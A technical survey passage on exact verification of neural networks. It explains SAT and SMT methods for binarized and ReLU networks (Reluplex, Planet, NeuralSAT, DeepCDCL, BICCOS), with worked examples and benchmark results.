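In the example, v equals r(5, 3). The encoding needs roughly n × k extra variables, which is 15 here and 5,000 for n = 100 and k = 50.

Their test networks had 500 hidden neurons in four layers. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses. The team used three versions of the MNIST digits: the originals (95.7 per cent classified correctly), rotated digits (71 per cent), and digits on photographic backgrounds (70 per cent). For each version, the table shows how many of 200 queries each method solved within 300 seconds. The largest change to a pixel, in brightness steps, is ε.

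| Digits | ε | SAT solver | SAT solver in two stages | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| Original | 5 | 191 | 188 | 165 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 198 | 170 |
| With background | 1 | 191 | 191 | 143 |
| With background | 5 | 104 | 116 | 70 |

The two-stage method first finds possible outputs for the first layer, then checks whether the remaining layers can turn them into a wrong answer. If they can't, it identifies which of those outputs prevent a wrong answer and rules out every combination that contains them.

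The SAT solver often solved a query by finding a counterexample. On the digits with backgrounds, it proved 138 images robust at ε = 1 but only 3 at ε = 5. The high totals for the other digits at ε = 5 are therefore weak evidence that the method could produce UNSAT proofs on that scale.

Integer programming did worse throughout. Kim and Luedtke attribute the difficulty of such programs to a loose relaxation. For the five-input neuron, let v be the output, either 0 or 1, and let a be the number of agreements. The usual inequalities are 3v ≤ a ≤ 2 + 3v. With two agreements the true v is 0, but if v can be a fraction, the inequalities allow any value from 0 to 2/3.

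Kim and Luedtke tighten the integer program by solving small problems one layer at a time, which fixes some neurons before the main search. This let them verify networks against larger input changes than earlier integer programs could. They still prefer integer programming because it adapts easily to different ways of measuring how much an input has changed.

### A solver that counts directly

Most of those clauses only encode the counting. Jia and Rinard's solver, MiniSatCS, instead stores each neuron as a single constraint. It keeps running counts of the literals known to be true and false, and applies the propagation rules when a count reaches its limit. On one large MNIST network, MiniSatCS averaged 0.66 seconds per query, while MiniSat, the solver it is based on, took 226 seconds with the sequential counter encoding.

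Jia and Rinard also changed how they trained the networks. A weight of 0 removes an input from a neuron's count, so a network with many zero weights is easier to verify. The usual method sets small weights to 0, but it leaves the convolutional layers dense. Their alternative, BinMask, learns separately which weights to remove. In the test below, both methods removed a similar share of the weights overall, and the solver had one hour for each of 40 MNIST images.

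| | Usual method | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights, whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights, two convolutional layers | 16% and 40% | 91% and 90% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% |

BinMask alone was not enough for a larger network, so training also penalized high thresholds. When a neuron has a low threshold, its output is fixed once a few inputs are known to agree. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the strongest penalty lowered the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.88 to 96.26 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, solving time fell from 206 to 0.009 seconds, but accuracy fell from 53.91 to 35.17 per cent.

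Jia and Rinard compared their results with those Kai Xiao and colleagues published in 2019 for real-valued networks of the same shapes. Xiao and colleagues also trained their networks to be easy to verify, and verified them with mixed-integer programming. The table shows results for the larger of the two network shapes. "Verified" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved the network's classification correct and robust.

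| Images and ε | Binarized: time | Verified | Accuracy | Real-valued: time | Verified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 s | 91.68% | 97.46% | 157 s | 95.6% | 98.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 s | 77.59% | 96.36% | 204 s | 59.6% | 97.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 s | 30.49% | 47.35% | 366 s | 41.4% | 61.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 s | 22.55% | 35.00% | 422 s | 19.8% | 42.81% |

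Across both shapes, verification was 338 to 2,440 times faster. Much of this gain came from shorter preparation. In the first row, setting up the mixed-integer program took almost all of the 157 seconds, while solving it took 0.27 seconds. A Boolean encoding needs no limits on hidden neurons, and the verifier can reuse it for every image.

Jia and Rinard describe the share of verified images as comparable in most cases. This is generous to the binarized networks, which were ahead in only two of eight comparisons (the second and fourth rows above). In both, the real-valued verifier timed out on enough images (24.1 and 5.4 per cent) to account for the difference.

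Their exact answers also showed that testing by attack can overstate robustness. One CIFAR-10 network resisted projected gradient descent on 22.79 per cent of images but was robust on only 11.13 per cent. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so the attack must use an artificial gradient. After Jia and Rinard improved that gradient and trained on counterexamples from the verifier, the two figures were 26.41 and 22.55 per cent.

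### Certified answers

Boolean reasoning avoids rounding errors, but a solver can still contain bugs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CryptoMiniSat-BNN, a solver that writes a proof of each UNSAT answer for a separate program to check. The solver stores each neuron as one constraint. Whenever its reasoning uses a neuron's constraint, it records a clause that follows from that constraint.

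For the five-input neuron, one such clause is (v ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3). The checker assumes that all its literals are false, so x1 and x2 are +1 and x3 is −1. Three inputs then agree, so v must be true, which contradicts the assumption. The checker therefore accepts the clause without the sequential counter's extra variables. Yang and colleagues also formally verified the checker, down to its machine code.

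They tested the system on 125 UNSAT queries, with a limit of 500 seconds:

| Solver | How it represents neurons | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | Built-in constraints | 125 | 124 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities over Boolean variables | 123 | 67 |
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |

On the queries that both solvers in each comparison completed, solving and checking together were 9 times faster with CryptoMiniSat-BNN than with CaDiCaL and 18 times faster than with RoundingSat. CryptoMiniSat-BNN was also about twice as fast as MiniSatCS, which cannot produce UNSAT proofs. While building the system, the team found a bug that made their solver propagate wrong values and would have been hard to find by ordinary testing. The proof covers only the formula, so an error in translating the network into that formula could still go unnoticed.

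The 125 queries came from a set of 960, and the other 835 had counterexamples. Yang and colleagues argue that for such queries, the number of counterexamples is more informative than their existence. Their counting program adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half. After m such constraints, it counts the few solutions that remain and multiplies by 2^m. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80 per cent probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The program produced checked results for 827 of the 960 queries within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 41 for the earlier clause-based version.

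### Exact answers about less accurate networks

Verifiers of real-valued networks usually use floating-point arithmetic, and Isac and colleagues warn that this can make the verifiers unsound. Binarized networks don't have this problem because their thresholds and counts are whole numbers.

Binarization reduces accuracy, especially on harder images. At ε = 2/255, the share of images verified for Jia and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 network was less than half the share α,β-CROWN certified for the real-valued network in the 2026 competition report. The comparison isn't direct, because the networks differ in size and training and α,β-CROWN had a longer time limit. But it shows that far fewer images can be verified for a binarized network, even though verification is exact and faster.

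Binarized networks are also rarely used outside devices with tight memory and power limits, and a proof about one does not apply to a real-valued network trained for the same task.

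## ReLU networks: SAT search combined with linear arithmetic

A Boolean formula can describe all of a binarized network but only part of a ReLU network. Each neuron's phase is a true-or-false choice, while the inputs, pre-activations and outputs are real numbers connected by linear equations. Two verifiers from 2017, Reluplex and Planet, therefore combine a SAT-style search that chooses phases with a linear programming solver that checks whether any real-valued input is consistent with those phases.

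### The DPLL procedure

Most SAT solvers build on DPLL, which Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland developed in the early 1960s. It repeats three steps:

1. Decide: pick a variable that has no value yet and guess true or false.
2. Propagate: apply unit propagation until it forces no further literals.
3. Backtrack: if every literal in some clause is now false, undo the most recent guess and everything that followed from it, then try the other value. If both values have failed, go back to the guess before.

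The answer is SAT if every variable gets a value without a conflict, and UNSAT if a conflict occurs with no guess left to reverse.

Adding one clause to the formula from the first section gives

(a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c), (¬a ∨ ¬c).

Suppose the solver tries setting a to true. The second clause forces c to be true, and then both literals in the last clause are false. This conflict rules out all four assignments in which a is true, so the solver backtracks and sets a to false. The first clause now forces b to be true, the third forces c to be false, and all four clauses hold.

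### Adding arithmetic: DPLL(T)

DPLL works only with Boolean variables, so it cannot tell that x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1 contradict each other. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT to formulas that also contain constraints from another domain, called a theory, such as linear arithmetic. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) describes a general architecture for SMT called DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory.

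In DPLL(T), Boolean variables stand for arithmetic constraints, and the SAT solver assigns them values without reasoning about the arithmetic. A theory solver checks whether the constraints selected by the current assignment can all hold at once. If they cannot, the SAT solver treats this as a conflict and backtracks. The theory solver can also report that the selected constraints imply another, which is called theory propagation.

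In ReLU verification, as Isac and colleagues note, only the phases get Boolean variables. The theory solver handles the remaining constraints, including the input region and the layers' weighted sums. The two kinds of search then correspond as follows:

| SAT search | ReLU verification |
|---|---|
| Variable | A neuron's phase |
| Decision | Phase split |
| Implied literal | A neuron whose phase the bounds settle |
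| Conflict | A refuted subproblem |
| Partial assignment | The phases fixed so far, which define a subproblem |
| Complete assignment | One linear program with no relaxation |

On the small network with the unwanted condition y > 2.5, a DPLL(T) solver that uses the triangle relaxation can go through the same subproblems as branch-and-bound did in the section on case splitting. Each subproblem that branch-and-bound discarded is a conflict for the DPLL(T) solver.

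This run had no implied literals. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, which introduces the verifier NeuralSAT, give an example that does. Their network has two ReLUs with pre-activations

p = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 and q = x1 + x2 − 1,

where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. The output is ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) − 1, and the unwanted condition is that it exceeds 0.

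NeuralSAT first guesses that q's neuron is inactive. The output is then at most −1, which is a conflict, so the neuron must be active and x1 + x2 must be at least 1. Since x1 is at most 1, p is at least 0.5. The other neuron must therefore be active too, and NeuralSAT fixes its phase without guessing again. With both neurons active, the output is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is also a conflict, and NeuralSAT has no guess left to reverse, so the answer is UNSAT.

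### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex") is designed to avoid most phase decisions. It extends the simplex method, which can search for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds.

Simplex starts by setting every variable to 0. It keeps the equations true but lets variables lie outside their bounds, and corrects these variables one at a time. Each equation defines one variable in terms of others, so changing one value usually changes several. Simplex can also pivot, which means rearranging an equation to define a different variable. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is outside them and no permitted change to the others can bring it closer. In the second case, the constraints have no solution.

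Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, treats a neuron's pre-activation z and output h as separate variables. It lets h differ temporarily from max(0, z), just as simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds. It first corrects any variables that are out of bounds, then picks a ReLU where h ≠ max(0, z) and repairs it by changing z or h, which may push other variables out of bounds again.

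In one possible run on the small network, the unwanted condition is y ≥ 1.5, which is non-strict because this form of simplex does not handle strict inequalities. The equations are z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = h1 + h2.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | z1 and h1 disagree |
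| Raise z1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | z2 and h2 disagree |
| Raise h2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | z1 and h1 disagree |
| Raise h1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | None |

The input (1, 0.5) gives y = 2, so it is a counterexample, and Reluplex has found it without splitting on either neuron.

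In the last step, Reluplex could have lowered z1 to 1 instead. That would have changed x2 to 0 and z2 to 1, so the second neuron would have needed another repair. Repairs can undo each other like this indefinitely. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs and related pivots for each ReLU and splits on its phase when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Each neuron needs at most one split on any search path, so the search always ends if Reluplex uses a suitable rule for choosing pivots.

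Reluplex uses a small SAT-style engine to manage its case splits. This design follows Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, who argued in *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories* that theory solvers become much simpler if the DPLL engine handles their case splits.

Reluplex also tightens bounds as it runs, including by backward interval steps like those in the section on tightening bounds. If the new bounds fix a neuron's phase, Reluplex doesn't have to split on that neuron. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the phases of the rest. If the tightened bounds contradict each other, Reluplex checks which split caused the contradiction and can undo several later splits at once.

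Bound tightening matters even more because Reluplex uses a loose relaxation. Bunel and colleagues point out that Reluplex replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with the flat limit h ≤ u. In the small network, this increases the area of a neuron's relaxed region from 2 to 6 and lets y reach 4 instead of 3.

Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations from the originals if the error exceeds one millionth. They say these checks and rebuilds increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee soundness.

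### Ten days of ACAS Xu queries

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks. All eight queries had counterexamples, and each solver had four hours. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

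They then checked their ten properties. In the table, times are averages per network, and "depth" is the largest number of nested splits, also averaged over the networks.

| Property | Networks | Answer | Time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 41 | UNSAT | 2.7 hours | 47 |
| | 4 | Timeout | | |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst-scoring advisory | 35 | SAT | 39 minutes | 44 |
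| | 1 | UNSAT | 8 minutes | 55 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 11 minutes | 22 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 5 minutes | 21 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 hours | 46 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 50 hours | 50 |
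| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | SAT | 11 hours | 69 |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | UNSAT | 28 hours | 48 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 hours | 49 |

Each network has 300 ReLUs, so the depths are between 7 and 23 per cent of the total. Reluplex may have split on a larger share of the neurons overall, because different branches of the search can split on different neurons. On property 1, it made about 37,000 splits per solved network, which is a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but the search still took hours.

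The solved queries took about ten days in total. In the later test by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN needed 281 seconds for the ACAS Xu queries it verified, even without clipping. Differences in hardware and in the exact set of queries are unlikely to explain a more than 3,000-fold gap alone.

Verification time also rose steeply with the size of the input region. In a test of local robustness, Katz and colleagues took one input to an ACAS Xu network and proved that the advisory stayed the same when every input value changed by at most δ. The proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. They also described a global version that compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs. This version has twice as many ReLUs and is no longer restricted to a small region, and they could prove it only for small networks.

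Reluplex was a proof of concept built on GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver. Its successor, Marabou, began as a new implementation of the same procedure with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Later work built on Marabou includes the conflict-reuse method of Elsaleh and colleagues and the proof-producing verifier PICID.

### Planet: choosing phases inside a relaxation

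Planet, presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), assigns phases explicitly, as a SAT solver would. It combines the SAT solver MiniSat with the linear programming solver GLPK. It also handles max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers. The phase of such a neuron specifies which input is largest.

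Before the search starts, Planet computes interval bounds and builds a linear program (LP) for the whole network, using a triangle to approximate each unstable ReLU. It adds the unwanted condition to the LP and finds the smallest and largest values the LP allows for each neuron. These new bounds give smaller triangles and a tighter LP, so Planet repeats the process until the bounds stop changing much.

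On the small network with y ≥ 2.5, the first round gives the same pre-activation limits that INVPROP found without an LP solver. The tighter LP then has no solution, so Planet proves the property before MiniSat makes any decision.

If this preparation doesn't settle the query, Planet starts the search. MiniSat's initial clauses state only that each neuron has exactly one phase. Planet then repeats these steps, leaving the slow LP check until the faster methods have nothing more to add:

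1. MiniSat applies unit propagation to the clauses it has and backtracks if there is a conflict.
2. Planet propagates bounds forwards and backwards through the network to find phases that the current choices imply. If it finds any, it returns to step 1.
3. GLPK checks whether the LP still has a solution with these phases. If not, Planet records a conflict clause and returns to step 1.
4. If every neuron has a phase, the LP is exact and the answer is SAT. Otherwise, MiniSat decides another phase.

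Step 2 takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving an LP. Suppose the unwanted condition for the small network is y ≥ 1.5 and MiniSat sets the first neuron to inactive. Then h1 = 0, so h2 must be at least 1.5 and the second neuron must be active. With both phases fixed, the LP has a solution at (1, −1), where y = 2, and Planet returns SAT.

Planet can also learn from an LP that does have a solution. It uses GLPK to find the solution with the smallest total output from the ReLUs that have no fixed phase. If that total is above 0, these ReLUs cannot all be inactive. With y ≥ 1.5 and no decisions, the smallest possible h1 + h2 is 1.5, which gives the clause (r1 ∨ r2). Minimising the outputs also tends to make many neurons match their true ReLU values. Planet stores the phases of these neurons as a combination the LP allows, and doesn't call GLPK again if MiniSat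 later chooses them.

Ehlers tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. In 500 queries, he measured how much the inputs could change before the prediction did. Gurobi and Yices alone were too slow to be practical. When he gave them the constraints from Planet's relaxation, Yices became faster but was still slower than Planet, while Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. This suggests that much of Planet's advantage came from the relaxation, although Gurobi is also more highly optimised than GLPK.

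Ehlers tested Planet on a digit classifier with 1,341 neurons by asking for an image that the network would score higher as a 2 than as any other digit, by a given margin. Planet found an image with a margin of 20 in about 4 minutes and one with a margin of 30 in 33 minutes. It proved in under 5 minutes that a margin of 50 was impossible, but could not determine in four hours whether a margin of 35 was possible.

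Robustness queries had a similar limit. Planet took under 2 minutes to prove that the network would not mistake one image of a 3 for a 4 when pixels away from the image's border changed by up to 8 per cent. It timed out after four hours when the changes could reach 12 per cent. Ehlers then allowed changes of any size but required the changes to neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 5 per cent, which makes the noise more like a stain on paper. Planet proved this version in 9 minutes.

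### Where the correspondence fails

Unit propagation is fast and never misses a literal that a single clause forces. Bound propagation requires arithmetic across many neurons and gives only outer limits on their values. The phases it fixes are correct, but it can miss other phases that the network forces. It can also miss conflicts, which is why the search on the small network needed a second split after making the first neuron active. Solving an LP can find more of these phases and conflicts, but Planet spent most of its time solving LPs.

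A SAT solver for a binarized network starts with clauses that describe the whole network. For a ReLU network, NeuralSAT and Planet start with clauses that encode only that each neuron is active or inactive. Unit propagation can derive nothing from these clauses until a neuron's phase is known, and even then it derives nothing about other neurons. Useful clauses have to come from the arithmetic, usually after the verifier has refuted a subproblem.

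Accounts differ on how far the early solvers used such clauses. Duong and colleagues say that Planet and Reluplex do without clause learning because they handle the case splits inside the theory solver. But in Ehlers's description of Planet, MiniSat stores a clause after each failed LP check. The claim is more accurate for Reluplex, whose developers report undoing several splits at once and list more advanced conflict analysis as future work.

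SAT solvers and GPU verifiers also search in different orders. DPLL follows one path at a time, so it can use what it learns from one conflict before making its next decision. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of subproblems together. If a conflict in one would have ruled out many of the others, the verifier has already bounded them. Batching may still be faster, because bounding each subproblem takes little time on a GPU.

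Isac and colleagues observe that most current verifiers do not use the DPLL(T) architecture. Some mix the Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely, while others separate them so strictly that little information passes between the two.

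## Learning from refuted cases

When a verifier refutes a subproblem, it shows that no counterexample has that subproblem's combination of phases. Ordinary branch-and-bound makes no further use of this fact. A SAT solver would record it as a clause, which can rule out cases in other parts of the search. Several neural network verifiers now do the same, using either clauses or equivalent linear inequalities.

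### Conflict-driven clause learning

After a conflict, DPLL reverses its most recent guess, even if earlier guesses contributed to the conflict. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which SAT researchers developed in the 1990s, first identifies the guesses that caused the conflict. It then adds a clause that forbids that combination and jumps back past any guesses that didn't contribute.

Duong and colleagues give an example with four clauses. With the variables renamed, they are:

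(¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c ∨ e), (¬b ∨ d), (¬c ∨ ¬d)

Suppose the solver's third guess makes e false, its fourth and fifth concern unrelated variables, and its sixth makes a true. Unit propagation then makes b, d and c true, and both literals in the last clause are false.

The solver has stored the clause that forced each of these values, so it can trace the conflict backwards. The conflict arises because c and d are both true. c followed from a being true and e being false, while d followed from b, which followed from a. So the conflict occurs whenever a is true and e is false, and the solver learns the conflict clause (¬a ∨ e).

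DPLL would have kept the fourth and fifth guesses and only changed a to false. It could reach the same conflict again after changing one of those guesses. CDCL returns to the third guess, where e is false and the new clause forces a to be false.

SAT solvers also restart from time to time. They drop all their guesses, keep the learned clauses and search again in a different order.

### One refuted case, two possible clauses

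To see what this means for phases, add a third neuron to the small network:

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) + 0.1·ReLU(x2).

The third pre-activation is x2, which lies between −1 and 1, so this neuron is unstable too. The largest value of y is now 2.1, at (1, 1). The unwanted condition is still y > 2.5, so the query is UNSAT.

Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 3 first and takes the active case. Backward substitution gives y ≤ x1 + 2 + 0.1·x2, which can be as large as 3.1, so the case stays open. The verifier then makes neuron 1 inactive. Now h1 = 0, h2 is at most 2 and 0.1·h3 is at most 0.1, so y is at most 2.1, which refutes the subproblem.

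The simplest clause, (¬r3 ∨ r1), negates both decisions, meaning that neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 1 is active. This clause is correct but useless for the rest of the search, which already satisfies it: neuron 3 is inactive in the other half of the tree, and neuron 1 is active in the remainder of this half. The same is true in any search tree, because every other branch reverses at least one of the decisions that led to the refuted subproblem.

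The term 0.1·h3 is at most 0.1 whether neuron 3 is active or inactive, so the refutation doesn't depend on neuron 3 being active. Neuron 1 being inactive is enough to rule out a counterexample, which gives the better clause (r1). The verifier can undo both decisions and treat neuron 1 as active for the whole query, including the branch where neuron 3 is inactive.

If neuron 2 is inactive, y is again at most 2.1, which gives the clause (r2). If neurons 1 and 2 are both active, y = 2·x1 + 0.1·h3, which is also at most 2.1. The verifier has now completed the proof by refuting three subproblems. Without learning, and with the same bounds over the whole square, it would have refuted the same three cases in each half of the split on neuron 3, six in total.

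Splitting on neuron 1 first would also have avoided the duplication, because neuron 3 would then never need a split. Neuron 3's weight is only 0.1, so BaBSR would have ranked it last. Clause learning therefore helps most when the verifier has split on neurons that turn out not to matter, which happens less often with a good branching rule.

### Why short clauses are hard to get

Shortening a clause by one decision doubles the number of phase combinations it excludes. In a SAT solver, finding the decisions to leave out takes little work, because the solver records which clause forced each value. Bound propagation combines all the weights, limits and decisions into a single number. If that number refutes the subproblem, the decisions were sufficient together, but that number does not show which of them were necessary. In the example, this can be worked out from a three-term sum, but in a real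 network the sum involves thousands of neurons, and earlier decisions may have changed the limits on many of them.

A verifier can test whether a refutation needs a decision by removing the decision and computing the bound again. But each test can take as long as bounding a new subproblem, so testing every decision may take more time than the shorter clause saves. Isac and colleagues avoid these tests by extracting the clause from a proof of the refutation.

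Large counts of excluded combinations can also be misleading, because a learned clause saves work only if the search would otherwise have met some of those combinations again elsewhere. On the largest network in their tests, with 62,464 neurons, Duong and colleagues found that learned clauses had 16 literals on average, and they point out that such a clause can block 2^62,448 combinations. But discarding a subproblem after 16 splits excludes just as many without any learning.

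### NeuralSAT: clauses and restarts

NeuralSAT puts CDCL into the DPLL(T) framework. It chooses decisions by filtered smart branching and checks them with an LP solver and linear bound propagation. When these refute a subproblem, NeuralSAT traces which phases it guessed and which followed from others. In the two-neuron run from the section on SAT search, the final conflict involved both neurons' active phases. One phase followed from the other, so NeuralSAT left the implied one out of the clause. Tracing implications cannot detect a guess that the bound did not depend on, such as the one on neuron 3 above.

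Restarts partly compensate for this. After a restart, NeuralSAT splits on the neurons in a different order, so its new search tree no longer satisfies the old clauses automatically. The experiments by Duong and colleagues allowed up to three restarts per query, each after 300 branches or 50 seconds.

They measured the effect of restarts on 60 image queries, all UNSAT, with a limit of 1,800 seconds each. To make the set hard, they had removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Restarts also lowered the median number of decisions by 9 per cent.

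This is evidence for restarts more than for learning, because both versions learned clauses. Restarting may have solved some of the extra 20 queries simply by changing the order of splits to one that suited them better. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would help little, since it amounts to rerunning the verifier with a different random seed, but they did not test that version.

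Duong and colleagues' comparison with other verifiers also gave mixed results. Across five sets of queries, NeuralSAT proved 411 properties and α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses, proved 452. On the 60 hard queries, NeuralSAT proved 58 and α,β-CROWN proved all 60. NeuralSAT ran with the same settings throughout, whereas the developers of α,β-CROWN had tuned about ten parameters for each set. NeuralSAT did far better than Marabou on large networks, and Duong and colleagues credit clause learning for this. However, Marabou reported errors on one of the large sets, and the two programs also compute bounds differently.

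According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the NeuralSAT team later improved its tool with "neuron stability", a parallel search and new restart strategies. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes the same three changes in a verifier called VeriStable and reports that together they solve 12 times more problems than NeuralSAT. Neuron stability tightens bounds to settle more phases without a decision. The parallel search replaces CDCL's backtracking because it examines several branches at once. Only the restarts bear directly on learning, and according to the paper they lead to better clauses on hard queries.

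### DeepCDCL: analysing conflicts in the background

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DEEPCDCL*, look for the necessary decisions directly. Their verifier combines the SAT solver in Z3 with Marabou, and shortens clauses with a method called elastic filtering, which Ehlers had also used in Planet:

1. Give each decision on the refuted path a slack variable, which measures how far a solution may violate that decision.
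2. Use an LP solver to find the solution with the smallest total slack.
3. Enforce the decision that needed the most slack, and solve again.
4. Stop when no solution remains. The decisions enforced so far make up the conflict clause.

In the three-neuron example, the best solution violates the decision on neuron 1 but satisfies the decision on neuron 3. Enforcing the decision on neuron 1 leaves no solution, so the method returns (r1) after one round.

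Each round requires solving a linear program, and Liu and colleagues found that the method often took too long. DeepCDCL therefore runs it separately from the search. In their tests, ten threads solved subproblems while ten others analysed refuted paths and put the resulting clauses into a shared pool. The analysers work on the latest path first, so that the clauses are still relevant when they reach the solvers.

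DeepCDCL gave 47 more UNSAT answers and 2 more SAT answers than Marabou. On MNIST, it solved 4 more UNSAT queries but 6 fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in SAT answers to search order. Marabou's threads spread out over many branches, whereas DeepCDCL finishes refuting one branch before moving to another, even if the counterexample is elsewhere.

A few short learned clauses can prune much of the search. On one UNSAT query, for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, Marabou examined 179 subproblems, while DeepCDCL learned three clauses of one or two literals each and examined 17. But DeepCDCL also splits the input region a limited number of times and uses simpler data structures than Marabou. Most of its overall gain was on ACAS Xu, where input splits work well, so the overall results do not show how much of the gain came from learning.

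### From clauses to linear inequalities

Unit propagation can use a clause only when all but one of its literals are false. A linear inequality can start to help earlier. The mixed-integer encoding in the section on case splitting gives each unstable neuron a variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. To turn a clause into an inequality, replace each literal r with δ and each ¬r with 1 − δ, and require the total to be at least 1. The two clauses from the example become

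δ1 ≥ δ3 for (¬r3 ∨ r1), and
δ1 ≥ 1 for (r1).

These inequalities are cuts. They remain valid when the relaxation lets δ take fractional values, so they can tighten a bound before the verifier has decided any of the neurons involved. Suppose two neurons, a and b, each have limits −2 and 2, and the verifier has learned that they cannot both be active. The cut is δa + δb ≤ 1. The encoding already requires each neuron's output to be at most 2δ, so the cut limits the sum of the two outputs to 2, where it could otherwise reach 4. Unit propagation could not use the corresponding clause until one of the neurons was fixed as active.

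*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which makes such inequalities usable on a GPU. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN's multipliers from phase decisions to arbitrary linear constraints. A general-purpose mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver generates its cuts while working on the same query.

This works well on small networks but not on large ones, where the solver may run out of time before it produces any cuts. On two sets of queries about CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers, the solver produced no cuts, and GCP-CROWN verified nearly the same number of queries as β-CROWN.

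### BICCOS: cuts from refuted subproblems

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get their cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. Suppose a refuted subproblem has the neurons in a set A fixed as active and those in a set I fixed as inactive. The cut is

(sum of δ over A) − (sum of δ over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

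where |A| is the number of neurons in A. For the refuted case in the example, A contains neuron 3 and I contains neuron 1, so the cut is δ3 − δ1 ≤ 0, the same as δ1 ≥ δ3. As Zhou and colleagues point out, such a cut does nothing for the rest of the tree it came from, for the reason given above for the copied clause. BICCOS therefore strengthens it by removing decisions:

1. It scores each decision by how much the bound improved when the verifier made it.
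2. It keeps every decision whose multiplier in the bound calculation is above 0. Of the others, it drops those with the lowest scores.
3. It computes the bound again with only the remaining decisions. If this still refutes the subproblem, the shorter cut is valid.

In the example, making neuron 3 active left the limit on y at 3.1, so that decision scores 0. Making neuron 1 inactive then brought the limit below 2.5. BICCOS would drop the decision on neuron 3, confirm that the case is still refuted, and add δ1 ≥ 1, which fixes neuron 1 as active everywhere.

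In the experiments, BICCOS tried to shorten each cut only once, and only during the first 40 rounds of branch-and-bound. This limits the extra work, which still took 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries.

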